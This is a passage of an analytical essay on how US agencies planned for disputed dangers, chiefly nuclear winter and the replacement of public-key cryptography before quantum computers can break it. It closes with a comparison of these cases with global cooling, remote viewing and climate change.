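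The 2026 assessment left climate out again, although it said extreme weather would continue to drive migration indirectly. Sikorsky (2026) observes in *US Intelligence Community’s 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change* that the assessment also described the Arctic as increasingly "accessible" without explaining why. An official deciding how many icebreakers or northern bases the country will need in 2040 must know how fast the ice is melting, and would have to look elsewhere for that information.

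## Nuclear winter and an agency judging its own weapons

American agencies studied global cooling and the Atlantic current as external dangers, but a nuclear winter would come from nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon owned more than 20,000 of them. In 1983 five scientists calculated that smoke from a nuclear war could darken and chill much of the world, including countries that took no part. Congress asked the Pentagon what this meant for its weapons and war plans. The Pentagon answered in 1985 that the effect was possible but that its existing policies were sound.

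### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city gives off enough heat to ignite materials kilometres away, and its blast starts more fires by breaking gas pipes and fuel tanks. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, which drives a column of hot air and soot upwards. Rain and snow clear most soot from the lower atmosphere within weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 km up, has no rain, so soot that reaches it can stay for years. Soot also absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot higher.

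Less sunlight then reaches the ground. Land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly, and rainfall changes within about two weeks, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review Congress ordered. Damage to the ozone layer lets in more ultraviolet light. Crops fail from cold, drought or lack of light. The season matters a great deal, because a temperature drop that would ruin a northern harvest in July might do little harm in January.

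Researchers largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth. They disagree about how much would get there, which depends on five quantities:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per square kilometre × share of fuel that burns × soot per tonne burned × share of soot that reaches the stratosphere.

If each of these could be half or double its best estimate, the true amount could be anywhere from 1/32 of the overall estimate to 32 times it, although the extremes require every error to be in the same direction.

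None of the five is easy to measure. Wood gives off relatively little smoke, while oil, tar, rubber and plastics give off thick black smoke, so a refinery may matter more than a suburb. Nobody knows how well the rubble of a flattened city burns, and building materials have changed since the Second World War, so the fires of that war are a doubtful guide. The height of the smoke is hard to predict because it depends on the size and heat of the fire. Real fires have provided only partial tests. *Nuclear Winter* (1986), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes a 1950 fire in Alberta. Smoke from the fire spread as far as western Europe and is said to have measurably lowered temperatures, but it lasted only days.

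### How the estimates changed

Scientists studying the effects of nuclear war overlooked smoke for decades. US government studies in the 1970s covered blast, fallout, dust and damage to the ozone layer. A Swedish journal had asked Paul Crutzen for an article on ozone, and in 1982 he and his colleague John Birks realised that smoke from burning forests and cities might darken the sky for weeks.

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan quantified the idea in December 1983. Their paper, *Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983), is usually called TTAPS after their initials. They found that in many simulated wars of several thousand megatons, average light could fall to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. *Climate and Smoke* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1990) restated the 1983 result as an average cooling of 10–25°C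 over land, and 30–35°C in the middle of continents.

One of the simulated wars used only 100 megatons, less than 1% of what the superpowers owned, and still cooled the surface by 20–40°C. Sagan (1983) concluded that governments should cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their existing size, below any level that could cause a climatic catastrophe. Most of the scientists GAO consulted doubted such a simple threshold existed, because the amount of soot depends on what burns as well as on the number and power of the weapons.

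TTAPS used a one-dimensional model, in which a single column of air stands for a whole hemisphere. The model could treat the planet as all land or all ocean, but could not simulate oceans warming the land. It had no seasons and spread the smoke evenly from the first day. Its simulated temperatures therefore fell too fast and probably too far, especially near coasts. The five scientists acknowledged these limits.

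In December 1984 the National Academy of Sciences found the nuclear winter theory plausible. It considered a war of 6,500 megatons and saw "a clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the northern temperate zone, but did not endorse any particular temperature. GAO gives the Academy's summer cooling as 50–77°F, which would be greater than the cooling in TTAPS. This looks like a conversion error. Temperatures of 10°C and 25°C equal 50°F and 77°F, but a fall of 10–25°C equals a fall of 18–45°F.

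Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, published milder results in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986. Their three-dimensional model included oceans, seasons and the removal of smoke by rain, and it predicted summer temperatures closer to those of autumn than winter. They considered the most apocalyptic versions of the theory very unlikely, but they still saw a danger because much smaller drops in temperature can ruin a harvest. An international study completed in 1985 had already concluded that the indirect effects of a large nuclear war, including those on farming, could be worse for the world than the explosions.

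Research slowed after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when Toon, Alan Robock and others used newer models to study a war between India and Pakistan. They found that even such a war could cause harmful global cooling, and that a war between the United States and Russia, with far fewer weapons than in the 1980s, could cool the world as much as the last ice age did.

In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated in more detail the fires that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would start. Most of the simulated soot stayed too low to affect the climate much. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that no firestorm had formed because the team had chosen a target with too little to burn.

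The two sides disagree mainly about fire, and a better climate model cannot settle that. Many studies skip the disputed step by starting with the soot already in the stratosphere. Piacente's *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* (2026) reports one such study, from the University of Exeter, about a war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. It assumes 5 million tonnes of soot, a figure that other researchers also use for limited wars, and does not test whether such a war would produce that much. With that amount, the northern hemisphere cools by about 1°C on average in the first year, with drops of up to 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States, and the disturbance lasts about six years. SDP Noticias' *El devastador número de muertes que provocaría una guerra nuclear mundial* relays a 2022 estimate that more than five billion people could starve after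 a war between the United States and Russia. That estimate needs the same caution, because it comes from the most extreme scenario in the study.

### What the Pentagon told Congress

In the defence law for 1985, Congress required the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, to review the science of nuclear winter, say what it implied for strategy, targeting, arms control and civil defence, and explain how his department would act on the findings.

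Weinberger (1985), in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, handled the science reasonably well. He accepted that a major nuclear attack could set off roughly the sequence the scientists described, but he had "very little confidence" that anyone could soon predict how much sunlight the smoke would block, for how long, or how large an attack would be needed. He quoted a Pentagon advisory group, the Defense Science Board, which thought the evidence allowed for either months of freezing or no long-term effect at all. He was expressing low confidence in predictions of nuclear winter, without claiming that it was unlikely.

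In early 1983, months before TTAPS appeared, the department had agreed to pay for the Academy's study. It was also funding three-dimensional models to replace the one that Weinberger criticised.

His most striking figure covered only wildfires outside cities. Two researchers working for the department had examined 3,500 hypothetical targets and found that such fires would produce less smoke than TTAPS had assumed, by a factor of more than 30 in July and almost 300 in January. The comparison showed that one TTAPS assumption was unreliable, but it did not cover soot from burning cities and oil stores, which the theory's most alarming cases depended on.

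### The case for changing nothing

Weinberger reasoned that the way to avoid a nuclear winter was to avoid a nuclear war, and that deterrence had done so for more than three decades. In his view, the worse a war would be, the more important it was to keep the forces that prevented one. He refused to rely on fear of a nuclear winter to restrain Soviet leaders, who might not believe in the effect or might not expect it from every kind of attack. In that case, he argued, large one-sided cuts could make war more likely.

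He also argued that the department was already making changes that would reduce smoke. Over about 20 years it had cut its number of weapons by some 30% and their total explosive power by nearly a factor of four, as more accurate weapons needed less power. He said that it did not target civilian populations, and that a change made too early might backfire. For example, exploding weapons closer to the ground might start fewer fires but spread more radioactive fallout.

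Much of this is persuasive, particularly the refusal to make deterrence depend on what Soviet leaders believed about smoke. But it does not show that the existing policy remained the best one. A policy's expected harm is the chance of war multiplied by the damage a war would do, and the climate effect may raise that damage much more under one war plan than under another. The figures in this table are invented.

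| | Existing plan | Plan that avoids cities |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war | 1% | 1.2% |
| Damage without a climate effect | 100 | 90 |
| Expected damage without a climate effect | 1.0 | 1.08 |
| Damage with a climate effect | 500 | 200 |
| Expected damage with a climate effect | 5.0 | 2.4 |

Without a climate effect, the existing plan is slightly better because it deters slightly more. With a climate effect, the plan that avoids cities does about half as much expected harm, even though it makes war more likely. If smoke instead made both plans five times as damaging, the existing plan would still do less expected harm, at 5.0 against 5.4. Weinberger's conclusion is therefore reliable only if smoke worsens every plan by about the same proportion.

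TTAPS gave some support to that assumption, since it found severe effects almost regardless of the type of war. But Weinberger rejected its figures, arguing that the amount of smoke could vary enormously with the target, the weather and the season. If he was right, the choice of targets mattered, and the obvious next step was for the department to compare how much smoke its own war plans might produce. Only the department could have done this, because outside scientists had to guess at the targets.

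Weinberger also asked for less proof for his own proposals. He treated uncertainty about smoke as a reason not to change targets. Yet he offered the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's research programme on shooting down missiles in flight, as a possible answer to nuclear winter, although nobody had shown that such a defence would work.

He also did not name any finding that would lead the department to change its plans. He wrote that new targeting options might be prudent as understanding improved, but he expected the uncertainty to last for some time. With no such finding or deadline set, the department could keep waiting for as long as the uncertainty lasted.

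### What outsiders found

Congress was dissatisfied and ordered a second report by 1 March 1986. GAO's review, published on 27 March, still described that report as due.

The auditors agreed with the department that the uncertainties were large, and found no consensus on what policy should change. But an official on the Joint Chiefs' planning staff told them that target planners counted only immediate blast damage. The department was leaving fire out of its own estimates of what its weapons would do while calling for better research on fires.

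GAO also pointed out a gap in the assurance that the United States did not target cities. Factories, headquarters and fuel depots are often in or near cities, and a bomb aimed at a depot can burn the surrounding streets even if the planner did not intend it. The assurance also did not cover what the Soviet Union would target.

The government spent about $3.5 million on nuclear winter research in the 1985 fiscal year and added $2 million for 1986. Scientists and officials drafting the research plan had offered options of up to $10.5 million in new money. Even the largest included no new money for policy studies or a database of targets, which had received $150,000 the year before. The White House science office, which coordinated the programme, wanted the science settled before anyone turned to policy, and one of its officials said policy assessments were at least four years away. The office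 objected that the auditors gave the theory more validity than it deserved by discussing policy at all, and it asked them to delete the funding options. The auditors kept both the policy discussion and the funding options in their report.

The government could have acted cheaply on civil defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had told Weinberger that it would be impractical to change its plans until the science improved. But a consultant to the Defense Nuclear Agency warned the same year that moving people from cities to the countryside "would not necessarily enhance long-term prospects for survival", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. Evacuees who escaped the blast would still need food, which strengthened Bryson's argument from the 1970s for larger grain reserves.

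The government's own researchers could reach unwelcome results about nuclear winter. Documents collected by the National Security Archive include a 1983 study from Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, which found that a nuclear exchange could "dramatically affect the atmosphere's temperature". The Defense Nuclear Agency expected "atmospheric trauma". A 1988 interagency study projected severe disruption of food production and distribution. This history does not show that officials hid the danger or that weapons scientists would not look for it. But the department that might have had to give up weapons or targets also held the secret data, paid for much of the research and decided how much proof was enough.

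### The reviews of 2025 and 2027

In a law for fiscal year 2021, Congress asked for another independent review, which became the National Academies' 2025 report. Its committee first examined classified computer models of the smoke that nuclear explosions would produce, then reviewed the public research on everything that might follow. This addressed part of the 1985 problem because outsiders could see data the government would not publish.

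The committee proposed four scenarios for future modelling, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. It noted that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries now own. Some had also assumed that each side would fire its entire arsenal, whereas the committee considered about half more likely. When presenting the report, the Academies recommended focusing less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

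However, the committee did no modelling of its own and did not link its scenarios to particular outcomes, so officials cannot learn from its report how cold a 400-warhead war would make the world. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their emissions, and in how people and economies would respond. Its doubts about how much soot the fires would produce, how high the soot would rise and how fast rain would remove it closely match those in the Academy's 1984 report. Weinberger's case for waiting assumed that researchers would narrow these uncertainties, but few people worked on them for nearly two decades after the Cold War.

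The committee's main recommendation is that different teams run their models with the same inputs in a series of comparisons. If the Los Alamos team and its critics simulated the same city with the same fuel, they could learn how much of their disagreement comes from the choice of target and how much from the physics of the fire. That would be more useful than another pair of studies with different assumptions.

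The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons laboratories, paid for the National Academies' study. The study's committee wants the NNSA to convene experts on realistic war scenarios and to coordinate better mapping of what would burn in cities. The agency has the expertise and the access, but its laboratories design the weapons whose effects are in question.

Ross (2025) thinks this interest explains much of the dispute. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, published in *Arms Control Today*, he observes that university and civilian scientists have generally found severe climate effects, while weapons scientists have generally emphasised doubt. He argues that the laboratories benefit from a strategy that keeps open the option of striking first, and that striking first would make little sense if the attacker's own harvests failed afterwards. The pattern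 is real, although the 1983 Livermore study does not fit it. Still, we cannot work out whether the soot would rise by looking at who employs the scientists, and Ross acknowledges that the university scientists were not politically neutral either. More practically, he complains that the laboratories do not work with the civilian scientists to agree on assumptions and methods. The proposed comparisons could lead them to do so.

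A United Nations panel may help bring the groups together. The General Assembly created it in December 2024, and its 21 experts are due to report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Their report will be the first UN study of the subject since 1988, and it will cover radioactive fallout, which the National Academies' review left out. Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos scientist whom Ross criticises by name, is a member, as New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact* reports. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the panel, and the United States abstained.

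The panel also faces pressure to support disarmament. At a consultation in New York in April 2026, participants were already suggesting that its findings could contribute to disarmament negotiations, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). If the panel wants to persuade the Pentagon, it will have to publish the fuel and fire assumptions behind its figures, including those that produce little cooling. It will still have to guess at the targets, because its published mandate doesn't give it access to any country's war plans.

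## Replacing codes before a quantum computer can break them

Mathematicians have known since 1994 how a large enough quantum computer could break the codes that protect most of the world's communications, but they do not know when anyone will build one. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, announced in 2015 that it would replace the vulnerable codes without waiting to find out.

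### What the machine would break

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open line. Each publishes one number and keeps a related number private, and an eavesdropper has to solve a very hard problem to find the private number. In RSA, one of the two most common systems, the problem is to find the two prime numbers whose product is the public number. For RSA-2048, whose public number has 617 digits, the best attack on an ordinary computer would take about 2¹¹² operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common system, relies on a different problem and uses much shorter keys. Both systems also produce digital signatures, which show that a payment or a software update is genuine.

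In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a factoring shortcut that works only on a quantum computer. To factor 15, for example, the method divides successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating with a period of four. Halfway through the cycle the remainder is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. With a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find the period. A quantum computer can process a combination of many powers at once and make them interfere with one another in a way that reveals the period.

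Codes in which both sides already share a secret key are much safer. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) explains that the fastest known quantum attack on AES, the standard code of this kind, effectively halves the length of the key. A 256-bit key would therefore still be strong enough. Getting the same key to both sides safely is difficult, so most systems use public-key encryption to do it.

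### Why the date matters now

A spy can record an encrypted message today and read it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). An attacker can't use a quantum computer to forge a digital signature until the computer exists, so agencies can wait longer to replace most signatures than to replace encryption.

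Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems holding long-term secrets should change codes well before a large quantum computer exists. The Canadian mathematician is best known for a simple test of whether a plan is in time. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years it will take to replace the codes, and *z* the years until the machine exists. An organisation should act now if

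*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose an agency's secrets must last 25 years and it needs ten years to change its codes. The last message it sends in the old code, ten years from now, must stay secret until 35 years from now. If a quantum computer can break the old code before then, even starting the change today is too late to keep every message secret for 25 years.

The messages at risk are those sent between year *z* − *x* and year *y*. If the machine arrives in year 30, the agency loses the secrets it sent in years five to ten, since older messages no longer need to be secret by then. If it arrives in year 20, the agency loses everything sent during the ten-year changeover and the five years before it. The agency cannot change *x* or *z*, so it can only reduce the loss by shortening *y*, and each year cut from *y* protects one year of messages.

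An official using the test needs to know only how likely the machine is to exist within 35 years, not exactly when it will arrive. Koblitz and Menezes reported that in 2015 the prediction companies most often heard from leading researchers was a 50% chance within 15 years. They thought this was probably optimistic, because people who build quantum computers have an interest in promising them soon. Even if the researchers were 20 years too optimistic, the chance of the machine arriving within 35 years was still 50%.

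By this test, changing codes is less urgent when secrets need protection for only a short time. A bank that replaces its payment cards every three years and needs ten years to change its codes is late only if a quantum computer can break its current codes within 13 years. The test leaves out the cost of changing codes and the value of the secrets, so it can't establish whether a faster change is worth paying for, even when a plan is late.

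### From a warning to a deadline

In August 2015, the NSA said in *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite* that it would move to quantum-resistant codes "in the not too distant future". It gave no date, and no standards for the new codes existed yet. In the meantime, it told customers with long-lived classified secrets to add a layer of encryption based on large shared keys, which they could do with existing products. It also advised organisations that had not yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much on them and to save their effort for the later change.

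The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, began an open competition for the replacements in 2016. Cryptographers around the world proposed algorithms and tried to break one another's. NIST announced its choices in 2022 and published the first three standards in August 2024. All three run on ordinary computers. Two rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, in which it is very hard to find the point nearest a given position. The third relies on hash functions, which scramble data so that nobody knows how to reverse the process.

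These eight years count towards *y* in Mosca's test, because an agency cannot install a code before someone has designed and checked it. If a government had waited for experts to agree on the date before starting the competition, it would still have had all eight years of work ahead of it when they agreed.

In May 2022, before the standards were ready, President Biden set a goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035. The NSA published its own list of approved algorithms, CNSA 2.0, that September. In June 2026 President Trump's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026) brought the date forward for the most important federal systems. The order does not cover national security systems, which handle classified information or support military and intelligence work. Those systems follow the NSA's timetable.

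| Deadline | National security systems | Other federal systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must support the new codes | |
| 2030 | Equipment that cannot run them goes out of use | The most important systems use them to establish keys |
| 2031 | | The same systems use them for signatures |
| 2035 | Every system must resist quantum attack | All remaining systems change over |

The NSA's dates come from ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*, and the 2035 date comes from Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The rule for new purchases is less strict than it looks, because products the NSA's programmes have already validated can stay approved for the life of that validation (*The 2027 Procurement Gate*, 2026).

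For information that must stay secret for 25 years, moving the deadline for replacing the codes that establish keys from 2035 to 2030 protects up to five more years of messages, but not those that foreign governments have already stored. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the Department of Energy, called the 2031 deadline "too late. Way too late," according to FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*. She has a point by Mosca's test, because a 25-year secret sent in the old code in 2030 must stay safe until 2055. But an earlier deadline helps only if agencies can meet it. Britain still asks large organisations to finish by 2035, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for "Immediate" Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports.

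On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of national security systems to replace their codes faster. It was particularly worried about firmware, the built-in software that controls a device. A device checks the signature on each firmware update before installing it, and the code it uses for this check may be fixed in a chip. If a quantum computer could forge that signature, an attacker could install false updates for as long as the device remained in service. The general rule that signatures can wait therefore doesn't hold for a weapon or satellite that will be in use for 20 years, and the agency buying one has to choose a signature that a quantum computer can't forge at the time of purchase.

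### The shrinking machine

Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make frequent errors. Engineers expect to combine hundreds of physical qubits, or more than a thousand, into each reliable "logical" qubit. Estimates of the machine needed to break RSA-2048 therefore depend on hardware quality and the error-correction method, as well as on Shor's algorithm.

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that the task would take 20 million physical qubits. Six years later, in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025) cut the estimate to under a million under the same hardware assumptions, though the calculation would take longer. He replaced arithmetic on very large numbers with approximate arithmetic on small remainders, which reduced the logical qubits needed from about 6,200 to 1,400. He also packed idle logical qubits more tightly,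 using 430 physical qubits for each instead of 1,352.

Two estimates from 2026 are lower still, but they assume different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* uses a more compact method of error correction. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* is about cat qubits, a special type of qubit, and assumes one of the two main kinds of error never happens.

| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time |
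|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, May 2025 | under 1 million | under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | under 100,000 | about a month |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | about 23,000 | 3.14 days |

In 2025 Gidney saw no way to reduce the number of qubits another tenfold without changing his assumptions about the hardware. The Pinnacle figure, which appeared nine months later, rests on different assumptions and so does not prove him wrong. But a planner who had read his remark as a lower limit on the machine's size would have been badly misled. Researchers are also reducing the number of operations. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes a search guided by a language model that brought the count below a billion, compared with 2.7 billion in the 2019 design.

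Elliptic-curve cryptography may be broken first because its keys are shorter. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, estimate that a quantum computer with fewer than half a million physical qubits could break a common 256-bit curve in minutes. They withheld the design of the attack but published a mathematical proof that lets others check that the design exists. If other teams do the same, the public will still learn how large a machine an attacker needs, but outside experts will find it harder to see how that size could be reduced further.

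No existing quantum computer can break the codes being replaced. Current devices have between hundreds and a few thousand physical qubits, and *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* stresses that the number of qubits matters less than making error correction, connections and speed work together at scale. The largest number factored would be an even worse measure of progress. Koblitz and Menezes noted that by 2015 researchers had used Shor's method only on 15 and 21, with simplifications that required knowing the answer beforehand. Once error correction works, progress from trivial numbers to important ones might be quick, so an official waiting for steady progress could get very little warning.

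Gidney supports a NIST proposal to discourage the old codes after 2030 and forbid them after 2035, although he does not expect a quantum computer large enough to break them by 2030. He writes, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow." This is a better argument for the deadlines than any particular forecast because it holds even if the machine takes another 20 years.

### Cost and weak replacements

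Agencies have to find every place they use the old codes, test the new ones and replace equipment that lacks the memory or computing power to run them. A 2024 White House report estimated that this would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035 for priority federal systems, excluding national security systems. Critics can fairly say that the government is spending this money to protect against a machine that may never exist.

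The reply to concerns about cost is that agencies replace most of their equipment within a decade or so anyway. MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration* reports that the White House budget office has told them to combine the change with normal upgrades. Buying a compatible device at the usual time costs much less than scrapping an incompatible one early. This argument supports a steady programme better than a rushed one, and the 2026 order weakened it by giving agencies only four and a half years for their most important systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* quotes one industry representative calling the new timetable a "brutal acceleration".

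A more serious objection is that the new codes might be weaker than the old ones. Cryptographers have attacked RSA for nearly 50 years, but most of the replacements have had much less scrutiny. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition, in 62 minutes, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* They did it without a quantum computer, so anyone who had already switched to SIKE alone would have been worse off than with RSA.

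The competition worked as intended in this case, because the attack came before SIKE became a standard. Agencies can also protect themselves with hybrid encryption, which combines an old code with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. If someone finds a way to break the new code with an ordinary computer, the old one still protects the message.

Hybrids would not help against a quantum attack on the new codes, since the same machine could break the old ones. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed a theoretical attack of this kind on the mathematics behind two of NIST's standards, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Experts said it fell far short of breaking either standard as used today, and the NSA continued to recommend lattice-based codes. But only one of the first three standards is for establishing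 keys, and it relies on lattices. If lattice-based codes were broken, stored messages that depended on that standard would be readable.

Officials and researchers responded by stressing agility, the ability to change codes quickly. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes agility, rather than faith in any single algorithm, as the real measure of readiness. Agility helps protect future messages but cannot protect any that an enemy has already copied. For the most sensitive secrets, the NSA's 2015 advice to add a layer of large shared keys is still the better protection, because that layer does not depend on the old or the new public-key codes.

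### Could anyone trust the NSA?

The NSA had a conflict of interest, since one part of it protects codes and another breaks them. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that it had put a back door into Dual EC, a standard random-number generator. Anyone who knew one secret number could predict the generator's output and so recover users' keys. Reuters then reported that the NSA had secretly paid the company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products.

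When the NSA turned away from elliptic curves in 2015, after promoting them for two decades, cryptographers looked for a hidden reason. Koblitz and Menezes examined several theories, including that the agency had learned to break elliptic curves or RSA, that it wanted to rush everyone into new codes it could break, and that it hoped Russia and China would waste fortunes on quantum computers. They found the evidence weak. Snowden's documents suggested that the NSA was no closer to a quantum computer than anyone else, and its work on one was only part of a programme costing $79.7 million.

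Koblitz and Menezes took more seriously the possibility that the NSA wanted a clean start after the Dual EC scandal. The agency had not consulted NIST about the announcement, and even researchers in its own defensive branch were surprised. An NSA official said instead that agencies with small budgets might spend their money on elliptic curves and have none left for the next change. The NSA's *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite and Quantum Computing FAQ* likewise says the agency wanted to spare users two upgrades in a row. Koblitz and Menezes objected that the budget argument made no sense for companies, whose security budgets 15 years later would not depend on what they spent in 2015.

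The budget explanation fits the advice well but does not account for the lack of consultation, so both motives may have played a part. Users did not have to settle the question. NIST chose the replacements in a public competition, and Russian and Chinese cryptographers could exploit a mathematical weakness as well as American ones could, so the NSA had little to gain from promoting weak mathematics. The Dual EC back door was different because only the holder of the secret number could use it. Outsiders could also test the new codes themselves, whereas in 1985 the Pentagon could ask Congress to trust a judgement about nuclear winter that depended on secret target lists.

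Suspicion returned in December 2026, when an investor quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) wondered whether a laboratory had found a way to break the old codes on ordinary computers. The government said that recent advances in AI posed no immediate, widespread threat to existing codes. Users of the old codes had the same reason to replace them whether or not the suspicion was correct.

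### Why planning was possible

People who expected a code-breaking quantum computer in 2030 and people who expected one in 2060 agreed on what it would do. They could put their dates into the same inequality and see whether the difference changed the decision. For secrets that had to last 25 years, the difference often did not change it. People who thought nobody would ever build such a computer could still discuss how large a chance of being wrong would justify the cost of replacing the codes.

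Agencies also had a defence that did not depend on a rival's cooperation. An agency can protect its messages by changing its codes, provided the people it writes to change theirs too. Iceland, by contrast, cannot keep the Atlantic current flowing by itself, and the Pentagon could not remove the danger of nuclear winter without changing its weapons or war plans. If the quantum computer never arrives, the agency and its correspondents will still have working codes. A list of where they use encryption will also help them deal with ordinary faults, which makes the list a no-regrets measure.

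Even with these advantages, the work has been slow. Shor published his algorithm in 1994, the NSA announced its plans 21 years later, and the last federal systems are not due to change until 2035.

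## How early planning compared with later scientific agreement

The NSA could plan without knowing when a quantum computer would arrive because cryptographers agreed on what one would do. Planners in the other cases had less settled science to rely on, since scientists were still arguing about how large the danger was, what caused it or whether it existed.

The table compares the cases. It has two rows for climate change because gradual warming and a collapse of the Atlantic current are separate dangers, as Schwartz and Randall recognised.

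| Case | In dispute when planning began | Whose science the agencies used | What the agencies did | The science now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global cooling, 1974 | Cause, and whether the cooling would continue | Mostly one school, that of Bryson and Lamb | Wrote two papers | Refuted: the world warmed |
| Remote viewing, 1972–95 | Whether it existed | A small group of researchers they funded | Paid for 23 years of research and attempted spying | Most scientists reject it |
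| Gradual warming, mainly since 1992 | Size and local effects | The IPCC, and scientists from many fields with security clearances | Released data and wrote assessments | Confirmed |
| Atlantic current, 2003 | Likelihood and date of a collapse | A National Research Council study and interviews with climate scientists | Commissioned one scenario | Open |
| Nuclear winter, since 1983 | Size | University scientists, the National Academy and the weapons laboratories | Paid for research and kept existing weapons policy | Mechanism largely accepted, size open |
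| Quantum code-breaking, since 2015 | Date | Published mathematics and a public competition | Began replacing the codes | Mechanism agreed, date unknown |

### Ahead of the field and behind it

American agencies acted on global cooling and remote viewing without a scientific consensus supporting either, and none ever formed. The two decisions were not equally bad. Climatologists were close to a better answer, and according to a history published by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), scientific opinion settled at the end of the 1970s on warming as most likely. Psychic researchers had no agreed result after more than a century, and there was little reason to expect one soon.

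The agencies followed the scientists on gradual warming, which kept them from backing the wrong theory but made them late. Verner Suomi, who chaired the National Research Council's climate board, wrote in the foreword to a 1979 report on carbon dioxide that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late" (quoted by Peterson and colleagues). The intelligence agencies finished their government-wide assessment 29 years later.

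The question about the Atlantic current has been open for more than 20 years, and the one about nuclear winter for more than 40. Nuclear winter is hard to settle partly because, as the National Academies describe it, each step in the chain of causes from the choice of targets to the effect on trade and harvests adds to the total uncertainty. An official who promises to act once scientists agree may therefore wait decades.

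Quantum code-breaking was easier to plan for because only its date was in doubt. Planning is harder when scientists disagree about the size of an effect, because agencies can't tell how much preparation is worth paying for. When scientists disagree about whether the effect exists at all, agencies need to test that first.

The table includes no case in which an agency committed itself to the view that a disputed danger was real and scientists later agreed.

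### Did the military see it first?

That gap counts against the popular claim that defence and intelligence agencies spot dangers before scientists do. Schwartz and Randall took the mechanism in the Pentagon's 2003 climate scenario from a study that the National Research Council had published the year before. WBUR's *Abrupt Climate Change* (2004), a public radio programme with Schwartz as a guest, quoted the scenario's conclusion that the risk should be "elevated beyond a scientific debate" and become a national security concern. A listener could easily have concluded that the Pentagon knew something the scientists were still arguing about.

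Scientists working in public were first in the other cases too. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 5–6°C, although he thought the doubling would take 3,000 years of burning fuel. President Johnson's advisers warned of the same effect in 1965. Many climatologists already expected warming by the late 1970s, when JASON, a group of physicists who advise the Pentagon, produced a report on carbon dioxide. That report is the best candidate for early military insight. Shor also published his quantum algorithm long before the NSA acted on it.

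Nuclear winter is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim. The Pentagon had studied the effects of its weapons for decades and had better data than anyone outside, yet two civilian chemists were the first to see that smoke might affect the climate. But the Pentagon quickly funded research afterwards.

Agencies have sometimes acted on published science before other users did. The NSA, for example, told its customers to prepare for new codes before any standards existed. Agencies have also collected measurements that civilian scientists could not, such as the Navy's records of Arctic ice. Both are useful, but neither means the agencies foresaw a danger that scientists had missed.

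### Asking the whole field

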